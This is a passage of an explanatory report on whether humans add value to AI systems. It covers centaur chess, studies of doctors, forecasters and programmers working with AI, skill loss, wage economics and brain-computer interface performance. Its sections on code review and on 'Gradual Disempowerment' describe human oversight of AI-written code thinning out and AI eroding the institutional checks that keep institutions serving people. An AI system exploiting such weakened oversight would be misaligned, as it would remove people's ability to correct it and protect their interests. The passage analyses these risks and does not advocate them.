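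Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had much more data. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 to judge the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the move the later program considered best. But when he ranked the performances by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the computers.

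Chess programs, which players call engines, were already catching up. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that only a few experienced human players qualified from the sixth tournament, in 2007, and that an engine running on 32 processors upstaged them. The most detailed later results are in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), a report on a 30-player tournament that Nickel directed. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had scored 53½ points against 42½ for engines playing alone. That is 56% of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 40 rating points. If the two sides had been equally strong, a gap this large would have occurred by chance about 7% of the time. The centaurs had also played White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. If each side had played White equally often, the centaurs would have led by about 52 to 44. Against a private engine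 on very fast hardware, they scored evenly, with 4 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws.

Nickel thought people could still help by comparing engines, choosing between moves that an engine rated equally, and deciding which positions deserved more time. They also made mistakes that an engine wouldn't make, such as entering the wrong move. In one game, Erdogan Günes had a winning attack but chose a drawn ending because several engines rated the attack no better than a draw. His opponent had been watching a different engine, which found the winning move.

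In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess within 24 hours and then beat a champion engine. The economics blog Marginal Revolution declared in *The Age of the Centaur is Over Skynet Goes Live* (2017) that "the human now adds absolutely nothing" to chess teams. AlphaZero's match couldn't show this, because no human team took part. But the human contribution was so small by 2014 that a few more years of progress probably eliminated it. Since then, a program has even taken over the job of choosing between engines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that switches between up to 10 chess programs and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

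Some correspondence players, who have days for each move, still believe they add something to the engine's play. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes their research into openings as a collaboration with the engine. It is hard to tell from results whether they add anything, since anyone who copies the engine's moves will play as well as the engine.

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who said that centaurs, teams of a human and an AI, had beaten AI alone for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. He expected people to become a liability in other partnerships with AI too. A commenter objected that chess and Go, unlike most human work, have fixed rules and no hidden information. Branwen replied that people had willingly generalised from chess when centaurs were winning. The commenter's point still matters, because a chess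 program learns from a clear result at the end of every game. Centaur chess is therefore a better guide to programming and mathematics, where computers can check much of the work, than to management or politics.

### Why most teams do worse than their better member

Other fields had enough experiments for a general comparison by the early 2020s. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone searched 5,126 papers for *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) and found 106 suitable experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

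People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale, which puts the average team ahead of about 74% of unaided people. But the teams did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the two working alone, so on average it would have been better to use only that one. This comparison is a little harsh on the teams, since an employer may not know beforehand whether the person or the machine will do better.

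A person working with an AI system can do better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while a person working alone gets 65 right. The person now sees the system's answers and has the final say. She can't tell which answers are wrong, so she overrules a fifth of the correct ones and a fifth of the wrong ones. That turns 18 correct answers into errors and 2 errors into correct answers, so the team gets 90 − 18 + 2 = 74 right.

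More generally, let a be the share of questions the system gets right, c the rate at which the person overrules correct answers, and w the rate at which she overrules wrong ones. The team's score is

T = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

The team beats the system only if w/c is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy, and w and c are the shares of its wrong and correct answers that the person overrules. If the system is right 60% of the time, the person must be more than 1.5 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a correct one. The ratio must exceed 9 when the system is right 90% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. Someone whose judgement stays the same will therefore make the team less accurate than the system alone once the system is good enough. This happens even when time doesn't matter, so it is a different problem from the one raised by critics of brain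 implants, who worried that the human part would slow the pair down.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. People who overruled about 9% of the AI's answers at random would also have scored 69%. The researchers who ran that experiment also had people classify pictures of birds with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone got 81% right and the teams got 90%, so the teams must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

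The other experiments followed the same pattern. When people were better than the AI at the task, teams outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, teams fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options, though the gain in creative tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

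Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, which produces text or images, and found nearly the same thing in 420 papers. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, by 0.35. AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers personally checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone, so most experimenters never tested whether the person added anything.

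Teams in the newer experiments did better when people and AI handled different parts of the job. This fits the worked example, because a person can't spoil the system's good answers if the system handles those questions alone. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

### Doctors and forecasters

A trial with doctors produced one of the largest gaps between AI alone and people using it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half of them could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while the doctors using it had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance.

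The comparison favoured GPT-4 in two ways. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave it, while more than a quarter of the physicians had used a language model at most once in their lives. Clinicians had also summarised each patient's case in writing beforehand, so GPT-4 did not have to decide what to ask and examine, which is a large part of real diagnosis. Even so, GPT-4 diagnosed the cases better than the physicians did, and having access to it hardly helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that nobody has tested why. The physicians may have asked bad questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

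*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes an attempt to design a better way for clinicians to work with AI. A clinician and a customised GPT-4 assessed each case independently, and the system then showed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82% to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, not significantly different from the teams' scores. The better design therefore recovered most of what the physicians in Goh's trial had lost, but the teams did not outperform the AI alone.

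Physicians gained more from GPT-4 on questions with no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care, and those who could use GPT-4 scored at least 6 points higher than those who could not.

Forecasters seem to benefit as well. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people a language model to consult while they predicted future events. People with a stronger model made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than people with a weaker one. Forecasts also improved when the stronger model was told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. This suggests that talking a question through may help even when the advice is flawed. But the experiment only compared people with other people, so it doesn't show whether they forecast better than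 the model alone.

Forecasters can combine human and machine predictions without letting either overrule the other by averaging them. Suppose two events both happen. A person gave them probabilities of 90% and 50%, and a model gave them 50% and 90%. Forecasters often score a prediction by its squared error, so each has an average penalty of (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13. The average forecast is 70% for both events, with a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09. Averaging helps here because the person and the model made their larger errors on different events. In an earlier study, Schoenegger and colleagues found that averaging human and machine forecasts gave better results than showing the human forecast to the machine and letting it revise its own. But if the model becomes better on nearly every question, averaging in the person's forecast will give worse results than using the model's alone.

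### Programmers who stop checking

Programmers have adopted AI faster than most professions, but in one study they misjudged how much it helped them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks in software they had worked on for about five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on nearly all of the tasks. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%.

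METR (2026), which ran that trial, tried to repeat it from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. Returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% said they had left tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. The true gain is therefore probably larger than METR measured, but we can't tell from this trial how much larger.

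Company records show a larger change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Ten months later, the average programmer submitted 44 a month, up from 21, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The paper attributes a 1.46-fold increase in each programmer's output to AI, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was statistically conclusive. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so other companies may gain less.

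A count of changes doesn't measure how useful they are. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but his estimate has the same problem because he assumes that each line of code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate.

The programmers' colleagues could not keep up with the extra code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the rest of the human reviews were approvals without comments. Programmers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, so the code did not suddenly get worse, although hidden faults can take years to appear.

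Reviewers at other organisations also commented less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI, and found that reviewers were leaving fewer comments per line than before on both AI-written and human-written code. The typical organisation's review rate was also about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written code, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently.

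None of these programming studies tested AI working alone. In the worked example, though, a person who approves everything without comment sets both c and w to zero, so the team's score equals the system's. That may be a sensible choice if the system is very good, but the person no longer contributes to the result, even though the company still counts the work as a partnership.

### A mind that includes its tools

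These experiments count the person and the AI as two separate contributors. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the boundary between a person and a tool is not always the skin. They imagined two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. They argued that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

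Clark and Chalmers suggested conditions to keep their thesis from making every library part of everyone's mind. In their example, Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure this condition was necessary. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. The dispute is partly about what we should call a mind, so an experiment would not settle it.

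If the thesis is right, asking whether the person adds anything to the AI may be like asking whether the rest of Inga adds anything to her memory. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark treated language models as the latest of many tools people have used to think. He compared today's worries to those of Plato, who had Socrates warn that writing would weaken people's memories. Clark also pointed to evidence that human Go players began trying more original moves after programs surpassed them. But he wanted people to become much better at judging which of a system's answers to trust.

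That advice is sensible, but it is in tension with the original conditions, under which Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts it without checking. A physician who trusted GPT-4 the same way would meet that condition and would probably score about 92% on Goh's cases, but she would contribute nothing of her own. If she examined every answer critically, she would be treating GPT-4 more like a colleague than like part of her mind. Calling the whole system her mind would also do little for her job prospects, because the hospital could run the same model without her.

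### Skills that fade

Clark's critics also worry about what people can still do when they lose the tool. Otto's notebook did not weaken his memory, which he had already lost. But most people who use AI still have the skills it replaces, and several studies suggest that using it can make people lose those skills or fail to acquire them.

In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 chatbots with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary version did 48% better on mathematics practice problems, but in a later exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints from their teachers instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice and no worse in the exam, so the harm seems to have come from getting the answers too easily.

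In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not.

Experienced professionals may also lose skills they already have. At four clinics in Poland, doctors began using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations that the doctors did without AI before and after this change. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% after it. The patients were not randomly assigned, and the doctors had become busier, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop.

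Losing a skill, such as taking square roots by hand, matters little if the tool that replaces it is always available and nearly always right. But in the worked example, the person is useful only because she can recognise the system's errors. If relying on the system weakens that ability, w falls towards c, and the partnership gradually goes from better than the machine alone to worse. A profession can also run short of experts if its beginners never do the work by hand.

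### Being worse at everything and still having a job

Economists argue that people could keep their jobs even if machines were better at all of them. They base this on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. The economics writer Noah Smith applied the principle to AI in 2024, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

Suppose an AI system can design 100 machine parts or inspect 20 in an hour, while a person can design one or inspect two. The system is faster at both. But if the person spends an hour inspecting two parts, she frees six minutes of the system's time, in which it can design ten more. If she spent that hour designing, the firm would get only one more design. If a design is worth $3, an hour of her inspecting is worth up to $30 to the firm.

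Her wage depends on the firm having a more valuable use for those six minutes of the system's time, which is worth $300 an hour in this example. If the firm could rent as many systems as it liked for $5 an hour, six more minutes would cost 50 cents, and the firm would pay her no more than that for the same work. Comparative advantage ensures that she can earn something, but not that she can live on it. Smith recognised this, and his argument relies on computing power staying scarce.

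One reason wages hold up in Restrepo's model is that another unit of computing always adds the same amount, A, to output, however many there already are. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued that this need not hold if production also requires something that nobody can multiply, such as land. A simple version is

Y = A·√(L(Q + H))

where L is the amount of land and, as in Restrepo's equation, Q is computing and H is human work measured in computing. An extra unit of computing, or of human work, now adds ½A·√(L/(Q + H)). If Q + H grows a hundredfold, that falls to a tenth of what it was, and wages fall with it unless A rises tenfold. Better technology does raise A, and AI might raise it very quickly, so the model doesn't say which effect will win. Cheaper goods would help too, but food and housing need land, and their prices might not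 fall with the rest.

Something like this happened to horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), counted 3.25 million working horses in Britain in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. He wrote that there was always some wage at which employers would have used the horses, but it no longer covered their feed. Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote for pensions. If AI makes a country very rich, its citizens could live well on dividends or public money even if nobody needed their work.

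### Whether institutions would still serve people

That solution depends on governments and companies continuing to look after people who contribute nothing to them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this support might not last. The argument covers the economy, culture and the state. Companies make what people want partly because people earn the money to buy it. Ideas and customs spread only if people repeat them, which limits how harmful they can become. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and risk losing their cooperation by mistreating too many of them. AI could supply the labour, ideas and administration instead, which would weaken each of these limits.

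Normally one institution can correct another, as when a government regulates an industry. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these corrections too. Companies that earned most of their money from AI could spend it on lobbying, and AI-written media could persuade voters that the result was fair. The officials who were supposed to resist might depend on AI for advice. People would hand over each task for a good reason, as the programmers did with code review, and might later find they couldn't take the tasks back.

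States that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Their rulers can pay for an army without taxing most citizens, and many of them give citizens little say in government. Norway is rich in oil but thoroughly democratic, and it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that people are more likely to keep their influence if they secure it before their work loses its value.

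Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to this argument. They do little paid work, yet governments in most democracies treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners benefit from living among workers, who are their children and expect to grow old themselves. A government that cut off the elderly would anger the workers it depends on. If nobody's work mattered, governments would no longer depend on workers, and people would have to rely on their votes, their property and whatever sense of obligation institutions still had.

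## 2004–2026: what brain-computer interfaces have achieved

People usually read an AI system's answers on a screen and type their replies. Musk and Altman hope that brain-computer interfaces will make this exchange much faster. Researchers have tested such devices in paralysed people for more than twenty years. The best implants let people move a cursor about as fast as a healthy person moves a mouse, and they have given some people back a form of speech. Nobody has yet shown that an implant makes a healthy person think better.

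### From a neuron to a cursor

Neurons signal by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. When someone tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex change how often they fire. This still happens in many people whose brain signals no longer reach the hand because of a spinal cord injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. An implant picks up these signals in the brain and sends them to a computer.

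1. Electrodes in the motor cortex pick up voltage changes from the neurons nearest to them.
2. A chip measures the voltage at each electrode thousands of times a second and counts a spike whenever it crosses a threshold.
3. A program, the decoder, takes the latest counts from all the electrodes and works out which way the person is trying to move, and how fast.
4. The computer moves the cursor, and the person sees where it goes and adjusts.

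To train the decoder, the person watches a cursor travel to a target and tries to make the same movement. The computer knows the cursor's direction at every moment, so it can look for the combination of spike counts that best predicts it. The simplest decoders give each electrode a weight and add up the results:

v = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

Here v is the cursor's speed to the right, n₁ is the first electrode's spike count minus its usual count, and w₁ is that electrode's weight. Suppose the first electrode records 4 more spikes than usual when the person tries to move right and 4 fewer when they try to move left, while the second does the opposite. With weights of +1 and −1, v is 4 + 4 = 8 when they try to move right and −8 when they try to move left. If both counts rise by 4 because the person is excited, the changes cancel out and the cursor stays still.

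Real neurons are noisy, so adding electrodes reduces the decoding error. If the noise on each electrode were independent, ten times as many would reduce the error by a factor of √10, or about three. The signals also drift as electrodes shift and neurons fall silent, and implants of this kind have often needed recalibration within hours. In October 2026 Neuralink reported a decoder that worked for weeks without recalibration. The company had first trained part of it on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings, much as developers train language models on plain text.

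### From BrainGate to Neuralink

*Neuralink*, by Zou, Sehgal and Sundar, dates the first human implant to 1998 and credits it to Phillip Kennedy. The longest series of trials began in June 2004, when Matthew Nagle, who was paralysed from the neck down, received the first BrainGate implant. It was an array of about 100 electrodes, like the one Warwick had tried in his arm. Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported in 2006 that Nagle could open simulated emails, work a television and open and close an artificial hand. A cable ran from a plug on his head to the computers, so he could use the implant only in supervised sessions.

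Neuralink's N1 implant is about the size of a coin, sits in the skull and sends its data by radio instead of through a plug. It has more than 1,000 electrodes on dozens of threads, each thinner than a hair (Fortune, 2024). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the company's first application to test the implant in people, then cleared a trial in May 2023. iTnews' *Neuralink wins approval for human study of brain implants* reports employees' complaints that the company had rushed its animal experiments. In 2021, for example, Neuralink put devices of the wrong size into 25 of 60 pigs.

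Noland Arbaugh received the first N1 in January 2024. Until then, Vance writes, he had used a computer with a stick held in his mouth. Within weeks most of the threads had pulled out of his brain tissue, leaving 10% to 15% of the electrodes working. Neuralink changed the software to make better use of the remaining signals, and his speed on the computer rose above its earlier level. In the second participant, 39% of the electrodes worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

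The company also changed its surgery. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of the company's announcements, reports that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. Surgeons had previously had to open the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, but in June 2026 they inserted threads directly through it.

The number of people with Neuralink implants has grown quickly. The Debrief reported three in February 2025, who were using their implants without supervision for an average of 6.5 hours a day. Human Progress, quoting Reuters, gives 12 by September 2025 and 21 by January 2026. Neuralink claimed more than 30 in November 2026.

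Neuralink says none of its participants has had a serious adverse event caused by the device. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If each person with an implant had a 13% risk of such an event, a group of 21 would still have a 5% chance of having none. BrainGate has a longer record. Daniel Rubin and colleagues reviewed 14 people who had lived with its implants for a total of 12,203 days by 2021. They counted 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious, but no deaths, permanent disabilities or infections inside the skull.

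No regulator has yet approved Neuralink's implant for sale. The FDA gave its speech device a "breakthrough" designation in May 2025, but Newsmax's *Neuralink Speech Device Gets FDA 'Breakthrough' Tag* (2025) explains that this speeds up development and review and does not mean the device works. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had let it start a pivotal trial, the kind that provides the main evidence for an application to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices well enough to become more independent, and whether the implant stays safe and reliable. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not disclose the trial's size or length, and that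 success would not automatically bring approval.

### Scoring a cursor in bits per second

Researchers usually score cursor control by asking people to select targets on a screen as fast as they can. The standard formula for the bit rate is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) / t

where N is the number of targets, C and W are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and t is the time in seconds. The formula treats one target as a delete key, which is why it uses N − 1. Each incorrect selection cancels a correct one, because in real typing the person would have to spend a selection on deleting the mistake.

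Suppose someone choosing from a 35-by-35 grid of 1,225 targets makes 54 correct selections and 6 wrong ones in a minute. Subtracting the wrong selections from the correct ones leaves 48, each worth log₂(1,224) ≈ 10.26 bits, so the rate is 10.26 × 48/60 ≈ 8.2 bits a second. Sixty correct selections would have given 10.26 bits a second, so a 10% error rate lowers the rate by 20%. With only four targets, the person would need more than five net selections a second to reach 8.2 bits a second.

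In 2017 three people with BrainGate implants scored 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second. Arbaugh later reached 9.51 with about 15% of his electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. In October 2026 Neuralink gave its record as 11.32, which would be about 66 net selections a minute on a grid of 1,225 squares. By the company's figures, able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second, so a person with a good implant can now control a cursor about as well as someone using a mouse.

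In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk predicted much higher rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits a second, and perhaps a million within five years. Over the next two years, the record rate rose by roughly a fifth. To reach a million by 2029, it would have to double more than 16 times in under three years.

Paradromics, a rival company, claims over 200 bits a second in *Think Fast*. The company played sounds to sheep and worked out from activity in their auditory cortex which sounds they had heard. The figure therefore measures how much information an implant can pick up from the brain, not how fast a person could choose what to send.

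### Typing and speech

Text needs a different calculation because some letters are more likely than others. After "th", for example, most readers would guess "e". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a letter of English carries about 1 bit if the reader has seen the text before it. At that rate, a five-letter word carries about 5 bits, although other estimates are about twice as high.

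The choice of formula can make the same performance look very different. Some Neuralink participants have typed up to 40 words a minute, or about 3.3 letters a second, by imagining finger movements. At Shannon's estimate of 1 bit a letter, that is 3.3 bits a second. The cursor formula, applied to 26 letters and a delete key, would give nearly 16. A good typist's 120 words a minute comes to 10 bits a second by Shannon's estimate and 47 by the cursor formula, so Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 does not mean that its users write faster than a good typist.

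Speech implants have produced text faster than other brain-computer interfaces. Surgeons place the electrodes in brain areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, and the person tries to speak. A decoder estimates which sounds they are trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words. For example, if the sounds could be either "I need some water" or "I kneed some daughter", the language model will pick the first.

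| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second, at 5 bits a word |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Attempted finger typing on a standard keyboard | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink finger typing (company figure) | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Clear spoken narration | 160 | 13 |

The speech implant was faster than the typing implant but much less accurate. The person who typed at 22 words a minute had a word error rate of 1.6%, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Francis Willett and colleagues reported an error rate of 23.8% for the speech implant, which ran at 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. At that rate, if errors were independent, only about 7% of ten-word sentences would be entirely correct.

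A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues reached 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size. At that accuracy, the system would get about 78% of such sentences right. Their participant, a man with ALS, used it at home. He spoke at about 32 words a minute, half the speed of the 2023 system, but people could understand him.

Other researchers have been trying to simplify the software. *Efficient end-to-end brain-to-text decoding* (Roth, 2026) reports a word error rate of 10.33% for a single network that turns recorded brain activity directly into sentences, compared with 11.06% for the best earlier network of that kind. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues skipped text and generated a voice from brain signals almost instantly, so the speaker could change tone or interrupt. Listeners understood nearly 60% of the words. Neuralink has started its own speech trial and presented early data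 at an ALS meeting in October 2026.

All of these people were trying to speak or move. A device that read silent thoughts would have to distinguish what someone wanted to say from what they were only thinking or reading. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that a word active in the brain may be one of several candidates that the person then rejects. The user has to select and confirm what the device sends, and more electrodes cannot remove the time that takes.

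### The dispute over ten bits a second

Musk blamed slow communication on the fingers, but Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the whole person is slow. They collected measurements of how fast people do many kinds of task, and most were near 10 bits a second. They calculate the rate from the number of different outcomes a person could have chosen in a given time. According to Meister, quoted in The Transmitter, a typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. How hard the typist hits each key does not count, because it doesn't change the text.

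Such measurements go back to 1952, when the psychologist William Hick timed people choosing among different numbers of options. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that each doubling of the options added the same delay. Each doubling also adds one bit of information, so if the delay is a fifth of a second, the person is handling 5 bits a second however many options there are.

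People's fingers might still be slower than their minds, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information without having to output it at the same time. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65/5.5 = 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards managed about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised binary digits managed 5. Blindfolded speedcubers also spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which would be odd if their hands were the bottleneck.

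The senses take in information far faster than a person acts on it. Each of the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits a second. The retina compresses this heavily, which is why Bostrom's figure for what reaches the brain was so much lower. Zheng and Meister estimate the ratio of sensory input to what a person does with it at about 100 million, and they have no full explanation for it.

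"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through any implant, so he could use a telephone instead. The paper argues that people feel their thoughts outrun their speech because they could think any of a thousand things in the next second, even though they can think only one of them.

Critics have challenged the number on several grounds. Zheng and Meister's own table lists rates from about 5 to 50 bits a second, including 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech across 17 languages. Part of that spread comes from the method. An estimate based only on neighbouring syllables misses some of the predictability of speech, so it gives a higher rate than one based on the whole sentence. But if speech does carry 39 bits a second, a perfect speech implant would be about four times as fast as typing, a speed most healthy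 people can already reach by talking.

Another objection is that the count leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He still called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, estimates that posture alone requires about 465 bits a second. He works for Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in promoting implants that record more data, but the point is fair. Somebody who controls a robotic body through an implant has to supply those signals or let the robot supply them. Zheng and Meister prefer to let the robot do it, with the user saying a few words and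 the machine handling the details.

Implants also need to record much more data than they send out. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* argues against using the low figure to decide how much neural data a device should capture. To produce 10 reliable bits, a decoder has to extract them from the signals of many noisy neurons. This is a good reason to add electrodes, though more for improving accuracy than for reaching Musk's million bits a second.

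The best remaining argument for Musk is that nobody has measured thought directly. Jiang accepts that people may have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, since the existing figures come from people using their natural bodies. People seem to imagine shapes and tunes faster than they can describe them, so these are plausible examples. But people may imagine them in far less detail than they think. Zheng and Meister make the same point about sight, which feels sharp everywhere but is sharp only at the centre.

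Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second is what Zheng and Meister would have predicted, but it only weakly supports their claim, because a cursor can select only one target at a time and people using a mouse level off at about the same speed. The support would be stronger if speeds stayed near 10 bits per second with many more working electrodes and tasks that let users express several things at once. The evidence so far suggests that a faster way to get information out of the brain would make a large difference to people who cannot speak or move and a small one to everybody else.

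### Reading, writing and reasoning

The interfaces described so far read signals from the brain. There are fewer results from writing to it, which means stimulating neurons to produce a sensation or some other effect. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain whenever his robotic hand touched something. His median time for grasping and moving objects fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

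Live in the Future describes a 2026 test in which a University of Southern California team read a patient's intention to step and at the same time sent back the sensation of walking, each with 92% accuracy, while a robotic exoskeleton walked. The test involved one patient, who already had electrodes in place for epilepsy monitoring, and someone else wore the exoskeleton.

Restoring sight has been harder. Zheng and Meister wrote that after decades of work every recipient of a retinal implant was still legally blind, and that the main companies had gone out of business, leaving abandoned hardware in people's eyes. In 2025, however, Frank Holz and colleagues reported that a newer chip under the retina improved the sight of most of the 32 people who completed a year of testing. Neuralink plans to bypass the eye with a device called Blindsight, which would stimulate the brain's visual area. According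 to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*, Musk said in January 2026 that the device was ready for a first human recipient once regulators approved it, and that its resolution would be low at first.

These devices produce sensations, but a person who wanted to keep up with AI would need to receive knowledge or skills. Jiang doubts that anyone could load a physical skill into a brain. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying it into somebody with different hands would not enable them to play. Stimulation might still help people learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge could be written into a brain. Zheng and Meister's figures imply a limit on how much anyone can learn by ordinary means. At 10 bits a second, without sleep, a person would take in about 30 billion bits in a century,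 which would fit on a memory stick and is ten times Minsky's figure.

An implant would add to reasoning if it made a person better at solving problems, planning or judging. The closest published result concerns memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded patterns of brain activity in epilepsy patients when the patients remembered something correctly, then stimulated their brains with similar patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. They had electrodes in place for medical reasons, and many had poor memories to start with, so it is unclear what the method would do for a healthy person.

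Bradford Smith, the first person with ALS to receive a Neuralink implant, has used a chatbot to suggest replies in conversation. It helps him answer faster, and he chooses what to say. But the chatbot runs on a computer, and he reads its suggestions with his eyes, as anyone else would.

### Plans that avoid surgery

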